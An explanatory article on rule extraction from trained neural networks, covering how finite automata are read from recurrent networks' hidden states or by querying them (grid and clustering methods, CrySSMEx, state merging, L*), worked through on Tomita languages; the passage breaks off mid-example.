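# Extracting Symbolic Rules from the State Transitions of Trained Neural Networks

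## What is rule extraction from a network's state transitions?

Rule extraction from state transitions is a family of methods for describing a trained neural network as a set of if-then rules. The researcher records how the network moves from one state to the next, groups similar moves, and writes each group as a rule, such as "in this state, given this input, go to that state". Most early work, in the late 1980s and 1990s, studied small networks that had learned simple artificial languages.

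A neural network (older papers often say "connectionist network") consists of units joined by links, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its link's weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into an activation, often a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. In a feedforward network, signals run in one direction, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, and the activations from one input do not affect how the network processes the next.

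A trained network's knowledge is spread across its weights, so nobody can simply read it off. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called such a network a "black box" and compared it to Pierre de Fermat's remark about his last theorem, in which he claimed to have found a wonderful proof but did not give it.

### Hidden states and finite automata

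A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and has a memory. Its hidden state is the vector (the list of numbers) of internal activations that it carries from one step to the next. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduces the many designs of such networks to a starting state and two functions:

*s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ)

*o*ₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ)

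Here *i*ₜ is the input at step *t*, *s*ₜ the hidden state and *o*ₜ the output. The first function computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and the second computes the output from the same pair. The weights affect extraction only through these two functions.

A finite automaton has almost the same definition, but with a finite number of states. Each state and input symbol together determine exactly one next state. One state is the starting state, and every state is labeled "accept" or "reject". The label of the state where a string ends determines whether the machine accepts that string. For example, a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's with an even number of b's needs only two states: "even", which is the starting state and accepts, and "odd", which rejects.

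| Current state | Input | Next state | The same transition as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | a | even | If the state is "even" and the input is a, stay in "even" |
| even | b | odd | If the state is "even" and the input is b, go to "odd" |
| odd | a | odd | If the state is "odd" and the input is a, stay in "odd" |
| odd | b | even | If the state is "odd" and the input is b, go to "even" |

On the string abba, the machine stays in "even", moves to "odd", returns to "even" and stays there, so it accepts. On ab, it finishes in "odd" and rejects. Diagrams of automata show states as circles and transitions as arrows, and each arrow is one row of the table, or one if-then rule. The four rules, the starting state and the two labels completely define the machine and determine whether it accepts any given string, whatever its length.

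Suppose a recurrent network has learned the same task from examples. After each symbol, its hidden state is a point in a continuous space, and two strings with the same number of b's will usually leave it at slightly different points. But the points that follow an even number of b's may gather in one region and the points that follow an odd number in another. If every a then keeps the hidden state in its current region and every b moves it to the other, the four rules also describe the network. Dividing the space into regions and treating each region as one state is called quantisation.

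Dividing the network's state space into regions discards information. Jacobsson notes that two states in the same region may lead to different regions on the same input. When they do, no single transition rule is correct for both, and the network's moves between regions appear random even though the network is deterministic.

### States of the network and states of the environment

In the example, the states belong to the network, but in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, "state" normally means the agent's situation in its environment. A transition there is one step in which the agent observes its situation, takes an action, and ends up in a new situation, perhaps with a reward or a penalty. For instance, a robot in a maze has a wall ahead and an opening on its left, turns left, and now faces a clear passage. The network that chose the turn may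 be a plain feedforward one, with no hidden state to carry from one step to the next.

Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist, extracts rules from steps of this second sort. His rules have the form "if the situation meets condition C, do action a", and further experience widens or narrows the condition. Jacobsson's survey of recurrent networks mentions the work of Sun, Peterson and Sessions (2001) only in passing, as an example of methods for non-recurrent networks in tasks that unfold over time.

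The two kinds of transition lead to different products. Changes in the hidden state give an automaton, in which each arrow is a claim about the inside of the network that can be true or false. Sun's rules specify an action instead of a next state. They are primarily advice about acting in the environment, so a rule can be good even in a situation where the network would have acted differently.

### From the weights of single units to recorded transitions

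The connection between networks and automata is much older than rule extraction. In 1943, in theoretical work on nervous systems, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how networks of two-valued units could implement finite automata. Rule extraction dates from Gallant's connectionist expert systems in 1988. An expert system answers questions in a specialist field from a store of knowledge, which engineers had usually written by hand as rules. Gallant used a trained network as the store and added a routine that extracted rules from it, so that the system could explain its conclusions. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to this routine. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, also dates the first method for feedforward networks to 1988. It reports many more methods in the 1990s, then a decline,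 and a revival in recent years.

The early methods read rules from the weights, one unit at a time. Take a unit A with links of weight 2 from units B, C and D, a link of weight −2 from E, and a threshold of 3, and assume that every unit is either fully on (1) or off (0). A is on whenever its incoming total exceeds 3. A search through the combinations of links finds four separate rules:

- if B and C and not E, then A;
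- if B and D and not E, then A;
- if C and D and not E, then A;
- if B and C and D, then A.

The number of combinations doubles with every additional link. Towell and Shavlik noticed that the four rules can be written as one, "if at least three of {B, C, D, not E} hold, then A." Their method looks for rules of this "M-of-N" form. It groups links of similar weight, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, discards groups that make no difference, readjusts the thresholds by further training, and then writes one rule per unit. On two molecular biology problems, for which a search through combinations had produced about 300 rules each, the resulting rules were nearly as accurate as the networks.

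These results depend partly on the choice of networks. Towell and Shavlik had built theirs from hand-written rules before training, and they assumed that each unit kept its original meaning. In most networks a single hidden unit has no particular meaning, because the representation is distributed over many units. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun proposed proving rules against the network as a whole. To test a conjecture such as "every input in this range belongs to class C", his procedure starts from the opposite assumption and computes, layer by layer, which activations would still be possible. If none are, the rule has no counterexample and must hold.

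Thrun tried this on a network that had learned the geometry of a robot arm with five joints, some of whose positions would drive the arm into the table. Under one rule, a position is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3 degrees. That rule covers 17.1 per cent of all joint settings. About 11 rules covered half of the settings, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4 per cent, since the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved and rules near it cover ever smaller regions. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rule sets exist for networks in general.

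Researchers first studied recurrent networks, which process sequences over time, by looking at their hidden states. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in simple sentences, saved its hidden state at each of 27,454 words, and grouped the results by similarity. Nouns fell in one region of the space and verbs in another, although the training had not labelled them. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already used the same kind of network on strings generated by a finite automaton. The network could learn to recognise those strings perfectly, and its clusters of hidden states carried information about the whole path through the string so far.

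Elman noted that the clusters are snapshots in which "the temporal relationship between states is lost". A list of clusters corresponds to an automaton's states without the transitions between them. According to Jacobsson, the early studies worked around this by naming the clusters after the states of the automaton that was known to have generated the training strings. For some networks that had learned their task well, however, the clusters did not match those states, so this method failed. From 1991, Lee Giles and colleagues therefore recorded which region followed which on each input, which gave them the transitions from the network itself.

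Jacobsson also suspects that researchers may have been predisposed to look for automata inside the networks because so many early tasks came from finite automata.

### The Tomita languages

Tasks of this kind have nonetheless remained the usual test, especially seven small languages that Masaru Tomita used in his 1982 work on learning automata from examples. A language here is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts those strings and no others. The Tomita languages are regular, and their strings consist of 0s and 1s.

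| Language | Strings that belong to it | States in the smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | No odd-length run of 1s followed directly by an odd-length run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | No three 0s in a row | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Some 0s, then some 1s, then some 0s, then some 1s (any group may be empty) | 5 |

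Language 5 is the earlier example with both letters counted. The set is useful because the correct automaton is known in advance, so anyone can check an extracted machine against it state by state. But it is a mild test, since a method that works on five states may still fail on a network that has learned something larger.

### Kinds of method and measures of quality

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies methods by the form of their rules, the range of networks they apply to, the computation they require, the quality of the rules, and "translucency", meaning how much they use the network's internal structure. Later surveys have mostly relied on translucency. Decompositional methods, such as Towell and Shavlik's, extract rules for single units and then combine them. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs.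 For example, Trepan, described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries the network and builds a decision tree from the answers. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

Automata extracted from recurrent networks did not fit the existing classes of rule extraction methods, because the methods that produce them usually examine the hidden state as a whole. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) added a "compositional" class for them, and in 2006 Jacobsson could place every recurrent method but one in it. The boundaries between classes are not sharp. Zhou counts Thrun's method as pedagogical because its rules map inputs directly to outputs, even though proving them uses the weights of every layer.

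For the quality of the rules, Andrews and colleagues used four measures:

- Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct answer on new cases.
- Fidelity is how often the rules give the same answer as the network, including where the network is wrong.
- Consistency is the extent to which networks trained separately on the same task yield equivalent rules.
- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules. Researchers usually estimate it from the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

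### What people want the rules for

Which measure matters depends on the purpose of the extraction, and Jacobsson distinguishes four purposes. The first is to learn about the data, with the network trained only as a means to that end. The second is to explain the network itself. The third is to verify that the network meets stated requirements before anyone relies on it in a safety-critical setting. The fourth is to find the network's errors, for instance by marking the states of the extracted machine that occur in wrong answers and tracing the fault back from those states.

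Zhou argues that the field has confused the first aim with understanding the network, and that the two need different measures. Suppose the network that counts b's miscounts in very long strings, but an extraction method might still return the correct two-state machine. This is the best possible result for someone who wants to know the language, but a bad one for someone who wants to verify the network, because the description no longer shows the fault. Several early studies, including those of Giles and colleagues, found that the extracted automata generalised better than the networks they came from.

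## How are rules read from the internal states of a recurrent network?

Most methods that turn hidden states into an automaton follow four steps, which Jacobsson sets out as a common recipe:

1. Quantise the space of hidden states, so that each point belongs to one of finitely many regions.
2. Feed symbols to the network and note its region and output after each one.
3. Build a machine with one state for each region and one transition for each move between regions.
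4. Minimise the machine, which means finding the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings.

Many methods build the finite-state machine while they are still collecting transitions, and some skip minimisation. Without minimisation, the rules are often longer than necessary, because a trained network tends to use several regions for what could be a single state. The standard minimisation procedure starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. It splits a group whenever two of its states lead to different groups on the same symbol, and stops when no group needs splitting. Each group becomes one state of the smaller machine.

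Minimisation never changes which strings the machine accepts, so how well the machine describes the network depends on the earlier choices of how to divide the space of hidden states, which of those states to examine, and what to do when two in the same region behave differently.

### The grid method

The earliest complete method divides the network's state space into a regular grid. Giles, Miller and colleagues presented it in 1991 in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, followed by a 1992 journal article, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. Fifteen years later, Jacobsson found that it was still the most widely used method.

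The networks in these studies are "second-order", which means that they multiply hidden activations by inputs instead of adding the two. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the same design and give its update formula, which in slightly changed notation is

*h*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *g*( Σⱼ,ₖ *W*ᵢⱼₖ *h*ⱼ(*t*) *x*ₖ(*t*) )

Here *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the activation of hidden unit *i* at step *t*, *x*ₖ(*t*) is the activation of input unit *k*, and *W*ᵢⱼₖ is the weight for that combination of units. The function *g* is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each symbol has its own input unit, which is 1 when the network reads that symbol and 0 otherwise. The terms for all other symbols are then zero, so each symbol in effect has its own table of weights for updating the hidden state, much as each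 symbol in an automaton has its own set of arrows. One hidden unit also serves as the output. Training pushes it towards 1 at the end of strings in the language and towards 0 at the end of other strings.

To extract a machine, the grid method cuts the range of each hidden unit into *q* equal intervals. A region is one combination of intervals. With *q* = 2, for example, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) lies in the region "high, low, low". The method then explores the regions by breadth-first search:

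1. Take the network's hidden state before any input. Its region is the starting state of the machine.
2. From this hidden state, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet in turn, and find the region of each resulting hidden state.
3. If the region is new, add it to the machine as a state and keep the exact hidden state that led to it. If the search has been there before, add only the transition and follow that path no further.
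4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state, in order of discovery, until every state has a transition for every symbol.

Giles and colleagues then minimise the machine and test it on the training strings. They start with *q* = 2 and raise *q* until the machine classifies all the strings correctly.

Pruning, the rule for re-entered regions, keeps the search finite. It also guarantees a deterministic machine, because the first hidden state found in a region represents the whole region. The output of that hidden state determines whether the machine's state accepts, and its transitions become the transitions of the machine's state. Other points in the region might give a different output or lead to different regions, but the search never tests them.

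Dividing the range of each of a network's *N* hidden units into *q* intervals gives *q* to the power *N* regions. Ten units with three intervals each give 59,049 regions, and thirty units with two intervals each give more than a billion. The search usually visits only a small fraction of these regions, but it must try every symbol in each region it visits, so it takes far more computation for a vocabulary of words than for an alphabet of 0 and 1.

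The group also extracted machines at intervals during training. When training succeeded, the machines eventually all accepted the same language as the correct automaton. In another study, Omlin, Giles and Miller raised *q* after training and checked whether the minimised machine stayed the same. Without testing the network on new strings, they took an unchanged machine as a sign that it would generalise well.

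### A correct machine from a faulty network

This sign can mislead, as a very small network shows. It has one hidden unit *h*, which starts at 0.9. For simplicity it has no sigmoid:

- reading a leaves *h* unchanged;
- reading b changes *h* to 0.97 − 0.9*h*;
- the network accepts a string if *h* is above 0.5 at the end.

With *q* = 2 there are two regions, "high" (above 0.5) and "low" (0.5 or less). The search starts at *h* = 0.9, which is high. The input a leaves *h* unchanged, and b takes it to 0.97 − 0.81 = 0.16, which is in the low region. From 0.16, a again leaves *h* unchanged, and b takes it to 0.97 − 0.144 = 0.826. The search has already visited the high region, so it stops. These four steps of the network give the complete two-state machine for an even number of b's.

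The network itself does not return to 0.9 after two b's, however. It is at 0.826, and the next b takes it to 0.2266 instead of 0.16. The two values move closer together as the string gets longer:

| Number of b's read | *h* | Network | Extracted machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | accepts | accepts |
| 1 | 0.1600 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | 0.8260 | accepts | accepts |
| 3 | 0.2266 | rejects | rejects |
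| 4 | 0.7661 | accepts | accepts |
| … | … | … | … |
| 33 | 0.4985 | rejects | rejects |
| 34 | 0.5214 | accepts | accepts |
| 35 | 0.5008 | accepts | rejects |
| 36 | 0.5193 | accepts | accepts |

This happens because the update for b has a fixed point, a value of *h* that it leaves unchanged. Solving *h* = 0.97 − 0.9*h* gives *h* = 0.97/1.9, or about 0.5105. Each b moves *h* to the other side of this point and reduces the distance between them by a tenth. Because the fixed point is slightly above the threshold of 0.5, the low values cross the threshold at the 35th b, and from then on the network accepts everything.

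A finer grid does not easily reveal the fault. With *q* = 10, the search finds five regions, at 0.9, 0.16, 0.826, 0.2266 and 0.7661, before it re-enters one. The three high regions accept and lead to low ones on b, while the two low regions reject and lead to high ones, so minimisation reduces the five to the same two states. The search needs about 440 intervals to be sure of reaching the 35th b. Giles and colleagues' procedure would never try so many, because its stopping test measures accuracy on the training set rather than fidelity to the network, and the machine with *q* = 2 already fits any training set of shorter strings.

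Trained networks can also fail on long strings. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained small networks on the Tomita languages. One network learned the language of strings containing only 1s and made no errors on strings of up to 15 symbols, but it rejected a string of a hundred 1s. Its hidden units had begun to oscillate after about the 30th symbol, and its output had fallen close to zero. Watrous and Kuhn still extracted a correct automaton from this network. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) attribute such failures to instability in the network's internal version of the automaton's states, and say that the sigmoid and the recurrent links both contribute to it.

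### Regions that follow the data

The grid does not depend on where the hidden states lie, so it may split a dense group of points and leave most of its regions empty. In 1993 Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced it with k-means, a standard clustering method. It places *k* centres in the space, assigns each recorded hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Each cluster is then a region. Zeng and colleagues still ran a breadth-first search, but started each step from a cluster's centre instead of the first hidden state found in the region.

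The number of regions no longer depends on the number of hidden units, so the method can handle larger networks. But the researcher has to choose *k*, and the centre of a cluster is an average, which may not match any state the network was ever in. Others have tried hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest points step by step, and self-organising maps, in which neighbouring centres move together. In 2006 Jacobsson counted eight techniques for dividing the space and found no study that compared them.

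Wang and colleagues later examined the choice of *k*. If *k* is too small, one cluster contains hidden states that belong to different states of the automaton, and the same symbol moves them to different clusters. If *k* is larger than necessary, minimisation removes most of the extra clusters, so they do little harm. They trained ten networks on each Tomita language and tried every *k* from 3 to 15. On average, they obtained a correct automaton in 75 per cent of attempts and attributed many of the failures to small values of *k*. They also found that the choice mattered less for networks with more hidden units, whose hidden states formed more clearly separated groups.

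All these techniques group hidden states that are close together, which is a weakness because a machine requires groups of hidden states that behave alike. In the one-unit network, the values after 33 and 35 b's differ by only 0.0023, yet the network rejects one string and accepts the other.

### Searching and sampling

A breadth-first search also examines hidden states that never occur in use. One artificial language in Elman's studies of prediction consists of the syllables ba, dii and guuu in random order. In this language, b is always followed by a, but a search also tries b after b and continues from the resulting state. When Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke applied the grid method to a network that had learned to predict the next letter, many of the states they found never occurred when the network processed real strings.

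The alternative is to sample the hidden states the network passes through as it runs on strings from its task. Watrous and Kuhn were the first to extract an automaton in this way. They recorded each hidden unit's activations, looked for peaks in their distribution, and placed a boundary halfway between neighbouring peaks. Then they went through the strings and entered each transition between the resulting states in a table. If the same state and symbol led to two different states, they shifted or removed boundaries to merge those two. If a state accepted at the end of one string and rejected at the end of another, they shifted or added boundaries to split it. They restarted the table after each change. They suggest that if no set of boundaries works, the network may not be describable as a finite automaton.

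The experiments used a simpler version, which treats hidden states as the same if no unit differs by more than a fixed threshold. It produced a correct automaton, though not always the smallest one, for every network that had correctly classified all strings of up to ten symbols. An automaton extracted from an imperfect network could still reveal the kind of error the network made, if not the exact length at which the error began. For example, one network for the language of only 1s wrongly rejected strings of nine and ten 1s, and its extracted automaton accepted only strings of fewer than eight.

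Sampling usually takes less computation than searching, and it does not require the researcher to set the hidden state by hand. Unlike searching, however, it does not guarantee that the machine is complete or consistent. The machine may be incomplete because some symbol never followed some state in the sample. It may be inconsistent because sampling records the moves of many points in each region, and points in the same region may move to different regions on the same symbol.

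### When transitions disagree

Suppose someone samples the one-unit network on a string of 40 b's, using the same two regions as before. From the low region, a b leads to the high region all 17 times. From the high region, a b leads to the low region 17 times, but the network stays in the high region the other 6 times, all after the 34th b. There are several ways to deal with these six moves.

The simplest way to resolve contradictory moves is to keep the most frequent one and drop the others. Schellhammer and colleagues did this in 1998 with a network trained on natural language, where sampling inevitably leaves gaps and contradictions. For moves that never occurred in the sample, they added a "rescue state" that the machine enters when it has no other move, so that it can continue with the rest of the sentence and guess. According to Jacobsson, neither change made the machine much worse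 at the task. Wang and colleagues also keep only the most frequent moves. In the one-unit network, however, this removes the six moves that show the error and leaves the "even number of b's" machine. Frequency does not show whether a rare move is a side effect of badly placed boundaries or a real but unusual action of the network.

Peter Tiňo and colleagues kept all the moves and gave each one a probability. In the example, a b in the high region would lead to the low region with probability 17/23, or about 0.74, and back to the high region with probability 0.26. This machine shows that the alternation is imperfect, but not that the network alternates perfectly up to the 34th b and never afterwards, because the probabilities average over the two phases. Tiňo and colleagues used such machines for networks that predict chaotic sequences, such as measurements of a laser, where a deterministic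 machine with few states is unlikely to succeed. Jacobsson points out that their machines are hard to compare with other extracted machines because they gave the probabilities of moving between states but not the network's output in each state.

Another approach is to change the network instead of the extraction method. Das and Mozer, and Zeng and colleagues, trained networks in ways that encourage the hidden states to form tight clusters. In the one-unit network, returning *h* to exactly 0.9 or 0.16 after each b would prevent drift and make the two-state machine correct for strings of any length. Extracting rules from a network with such clusters is almost trivial. But this approach does not help explain an existing network, because a network trained for easy extraction may solve the task differently from one trained normally.

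### Splitting regions until the next state is predictable

Jacobsson's own method, CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), splits a region when transitions from it disagree. In the one-unit network, a b leads from the high region to the low one only if *h* is at least 0.5222. Splitting the high region at that value makes both parts predictable. The low region then becomes unpredictable, because a b from there may lead to either part, so the method splits it too, at about 0.4975. The splitting continues backwards, one b at a time, and ends with 35 states. Of these, 34 count the b's from 0 to 33, and the last accepts everything from the 34th b onwards. This machine agrees with the network on every string, unlike the two-state machine, which describes the language that the network should have learned.

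CrySSMEx carries out such splits automatically, on a fixed record of the network's hidden states, inputs and outputs:

1. Treat the whole space as one region, which gives a machine with a single state.
2. For each state, check whether the input symbol determines the output. If it does not, take the symbol that leaves the most uncertainty and label the hidden states recorded with that symbol by the output that followed.
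3. If the output is certain but the next state is not, label the hidden states by the next state instead.
4. Split the region so that hidden states with different labels fall in different parts. To do this the method uses the average of each labelled group as a centre, and splits again where this does not separate them.
5. Rebuild the machine, and merge states if nothing in the record distinguishes them.
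6. Repeat from step 2 until every transition is certain.

A state may seem unpredictable only because it leads to two states that are really the same. Without merging in each round, the method would split that state unnecessarily, then the states that lead to it, and so on.

CrySSMEx does not require the number of clusters to be chosen in advance, and its regions can be small where the network's behaviour changes quickly and large elsewhere. For the language of ba, dii and guuu, it produced a three-state machine in three rounds. Jacobsson also tried it on 100 networks with two hidden units that had learned to predict strings of *n* a's followed by *n* b's, with *n* from 1 to 10, and it produced an 11-state machine for every network. A grid typically needed at least 40 intervals per unit before the extracted machine behaved like the network, and that machine had between 25 and 70 states. CrySSMEx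 also worked on an untrained network of 1,000 hidden units with small random weights. In six rounds it produced a 19-state machine that described the rises and falls of the network's output, whereas a grid with only two intervals per unit would have 2 to the power 1,000 regions.

With too few recorded strings, CrySSMEx sometimes looped, merging states it had just split. On chaotic systems, where tiny differences between states keep growing, it did not finish, and the number of states grew exponentially from round to round (Kolen's objection to quantisation starts from such systems). When it does finish, the machine is certain to match the network only on the recorded strings, so a record without strings of 35 b's would again give the machine with two states.

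The machines can also become too large to read. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied a version of CrySSMEx to a network with a recurrent layer of 1,000 units, which had learned to predict the next word in simple English sentences. They recorded the network on 200 new sentences in which male and female nouns had swapped their usual roles. After one round, the machine had five states and already showed the network's simple strategy of predicting "that" after almost every noun, which is always grammatical in this language. When the method finished after 38 rounds, the machine reproduced the network's predictions exactly but was very hard to read, partly because CrySSMEx gives a transition that occurred once the same importance as one that occurred a hundred times. Schellhammer and colleagues' rule keeps the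 machine small by discarding rare transitions. A user of CrySSMEx can get a readable machine by stopping at an early round, but some of its transitions will be only probable.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

A method can also start with a separate state for every string and merge those that belong together, instead of splitting one large region. A prefix tree is a machine with one state for each beginning of each string in a sample. For the string ab, its three states represent the empty string, a and ab. The tree classifies the sample perfectly but has no transitions for anything else. Merging two of its states can create a loop, which lets the machine handle strings of any length. Alquézar and Sanfeliu built machines from recurrent networks this way in 1994, repeatedly merging the two states whose hidden states in the network were closest, until another merger would have contradicted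 the training strings.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, developed the idea further. They run the network on each string in the sample and label every state of the tree with the network's hidden state and its decision to accept or reject at that point. They merge two states if the decisions match and the cosine similarity of the hidden states reaches a threshold, normally 0.99. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then minimise the resulting machine.

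The argument for this threshold starts from the hidden units' activations, which lie between −1 and 1 and tend to move towards these extremes during training. If every unit were exactly at an extreme, the network would have only finitely many hidden states and would be a finite automaton. Two such states with *d* units must be identical if their similarity is above 1 − 1/*d*, which is 0.99 for the 100 units that Merrill and Tsilivis used. When they lowered the required similarity to 0.5 for Tomita language 2, the method merged too many states and returned a machine that accepted only the empty string.

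With 300 sample strings, the method found the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, it found the correct automaton in three runs out of five and agreed with the network on an average of 99.6 per cent of test strings. K-means did about as well as chance on that language. The researcher does not have to set the number of states beforehand, but must choose a similarity threshold instead of *k*. The tree can contain only what the network did on the sample. The strings in this experiment had ten symbols, too few to show a drift like the one in the one-unit network.

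Merrill and Tsilivis also found that automata became easier to extract when training continued after a network had reached perfect accuracy on test strings, which took only one or two passes through the training data. For language 6, a network after 20 passes yielded the correct automaton from far fewer sample strings than the same network after two passes. For most of the languages, the merged machine also tended to have fewer states before minimisation with more training, as if training had been merging hidden states that play the same role. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that this happens because the activations move closer to the extremes. If so, the quality of an extracted machine depends on when training stopped, even among networks that give identical answers.

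### From toy languages to real words

Almost all of these results come from artificial languages with a handful of symbols. In January 2026, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden applied the same approach to real words in dozens of languages in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. A finite-state transducer is a finite automaton whose transitions also write output, so it turns one string into another. For example, it can turn "run" with the label "third person singular present" into "runs". Transducers are fast and need little memory, which makes them useful in phone keyboards, but an expert may need about forty hours to write one by hand for a single language.

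Ginn and colleagues combine several of the ideas above. They first align the letters of each input word with those of the output word, and train a simple recurrent network to produce the output step by step. A penalty during training limits how much the network can enlarge differences between hidden states, to encourage it to settle into a few stable ones. Too strong a penalty could do harm, because the trouble in the one-unit network is that the difference between "even" and "odd" keeps shrinking. Next they record hidden states and group them by k-means. When a cluster has two conflicting moves on the same symbol, they drop one if it is rare. If both are common, they split the cluster with a classifier that separates the hidden states behind each move. This is a compromise between CrySSMEx and Schellhammer and colleagues' rule, and a threshold decides which one applies.

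They also run the network on invented inputs as well as the training words, because the transducer cannot process a word if even one of the transitions the word requires is missing. Leaving out the invented inputs lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points on the word-inflection and pronunciation tasks where they tested this.

For word inflection, the extracted transducers gave the correct form for more than 80 per cent of unseen test items in 11 of the 22 languages reported. An older algorithm that learns transducers directly from examples, without a network, stayed below 65 per cent in every language. In Cebuano, the extracted transducer and one written by a human expert were both 86.5 per cent accurate. In Tagalog, the extracted transducer reached 38 per cent, while the expert's reached 78 per cent.

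Pronunciation was harder, with accuracies from 6 per cent for Korean to 60 per cent for Romanian. This is partly because the network has to choose a sound for each letter before it reads the next one. The letter c sounds different in "cat" and "cent", but when the network chooses the sound, its hidden states don't yet contain the following letter, and grouping them differently can't add that information. Ginn and colleagues chose simple recurrent networks because earlier studies had found it much harder to extract accurate automata from gated networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which have additional mechanisms for storing information over many steps.

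Ginn and colleagues wanted a useful transducer, so they measured accuracy on the task rather than fidelity to the network. The extracted transducers are also not easy to read as explanations. The one for Cebuano has 280 states, compared with 30 in the expert's.

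## How are rules extracted by questioning the network from outside?

A researcher can also run the network on chosen strings and build an automaton from its outputs, without examining the hidden states. Andrews and colleagues classify such methods as pedagogical. These methods work even when the network's weights are secret, and they do not require the hidden states to form clusters.

### Labelling every short string

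Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, record the network's answer to every string up to a chosen length and give the list to an algorithm that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin published in 1973. They first proposed this method in 1999, in *Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks using a symbolic machine learning algorithm*. The algorithm arranges the strings in a prefix tree and labels each state "accept" or "reject". Starting from the shortest strings, it merges a state with an earlier one if the labels below them agree as far down as both branches go. Merrill and Tsilivis also merge the states of a prefix tree, but they compare hidden states, whereas this algorithm compares only answers.

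Vahed and Omlin expected questioning the network from outside to give higher fidelity than clustering its hidden states. Clustering methods assume that each cluster of hidden states corresponds to a state of an automaton. A thorough search for clusters takes too much computation, so these methods limit either the number of clusters or the part of the space they explore. According to Vahed and Omlin, these limits can produce an automaton that disagrees with the network, perhaps even on the training strings.

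The method was tested on networks trained on a single language, defined by a randomly generated automaton with ten states. It returned the correct automaton more often than clustering did. Jacobsson found no other experiment that compared different extraction techniques, but a result on one language is weak evidence that the method is better in general.

The main drawback is the number of strings. With two symbols, there are 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols and 2,097,151 of up to twenty. With 28 symbols, there are 17.8 million strings of up to five. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the length of the strings. The error in the previous section's one-unit network appears at the 35th b, so a list that reached it would contain about 69 billion strings.

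Using only some of the strings is also difficult, because finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The same problem arises when learning an automaton directly from the network's training data. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) gives two more reasons for using the network instead: the training data may no longer be available, and networks often generalise better from the data than algorithms that learn automata.

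### Angluin's L* algorithm

The problem becomes much easier if the algorithm can choose the strings itself. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L* (pronounced "L star"), which finds the smallest automaton for any regular language. It needs answers to two kinds of query, which Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defines for sets in general:

- A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language.
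- An equivalence query asks whether a given automaton accepts exactly the strings of the language. If it does not, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string and each column for an ending. The entry is 1 if the beginning and the ending together form a string in the language, and 0 if not. Two beginnings with the same row count as the same state, because no ending in the table distinguishes them. The upper part of the table contains the beginnings that represent states. The lower part contains the same beginnings extended by one symbol, which give the transitions.

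1. Start with the empty string as the only upper row and the only column. Add a lower row for each symbol, and fill in the table with membership queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every lower row equals some upper row. If one does not, it represents a new state. Move it to the upper part and add its one-symbol extensions below.
3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that equal upper rows remain equal when the same symbol extends both beginnings. If they do not, the two beginnings lead to different states. Add a column with an ending that separates them.
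4. When the table is closed and consistent, build an automaton with one state for each distinct upper row, and make an equivalence query.
5. If the answer is a counterexample, add it and all its beginnings to the upper part, and return to step 2.

Mayr works through L* for the language that contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. This is Tomita language 2 with a for 1 and b for 0. The table starts with the empty string in the upper part, with the entry 1, and a and b in the lower part, both with the entry 0. The table is not closed, because no upper row has a 0. L* therefore moves a to the upper part and adds two lower rows, aa with the entry 0 and ab with the entry 1.

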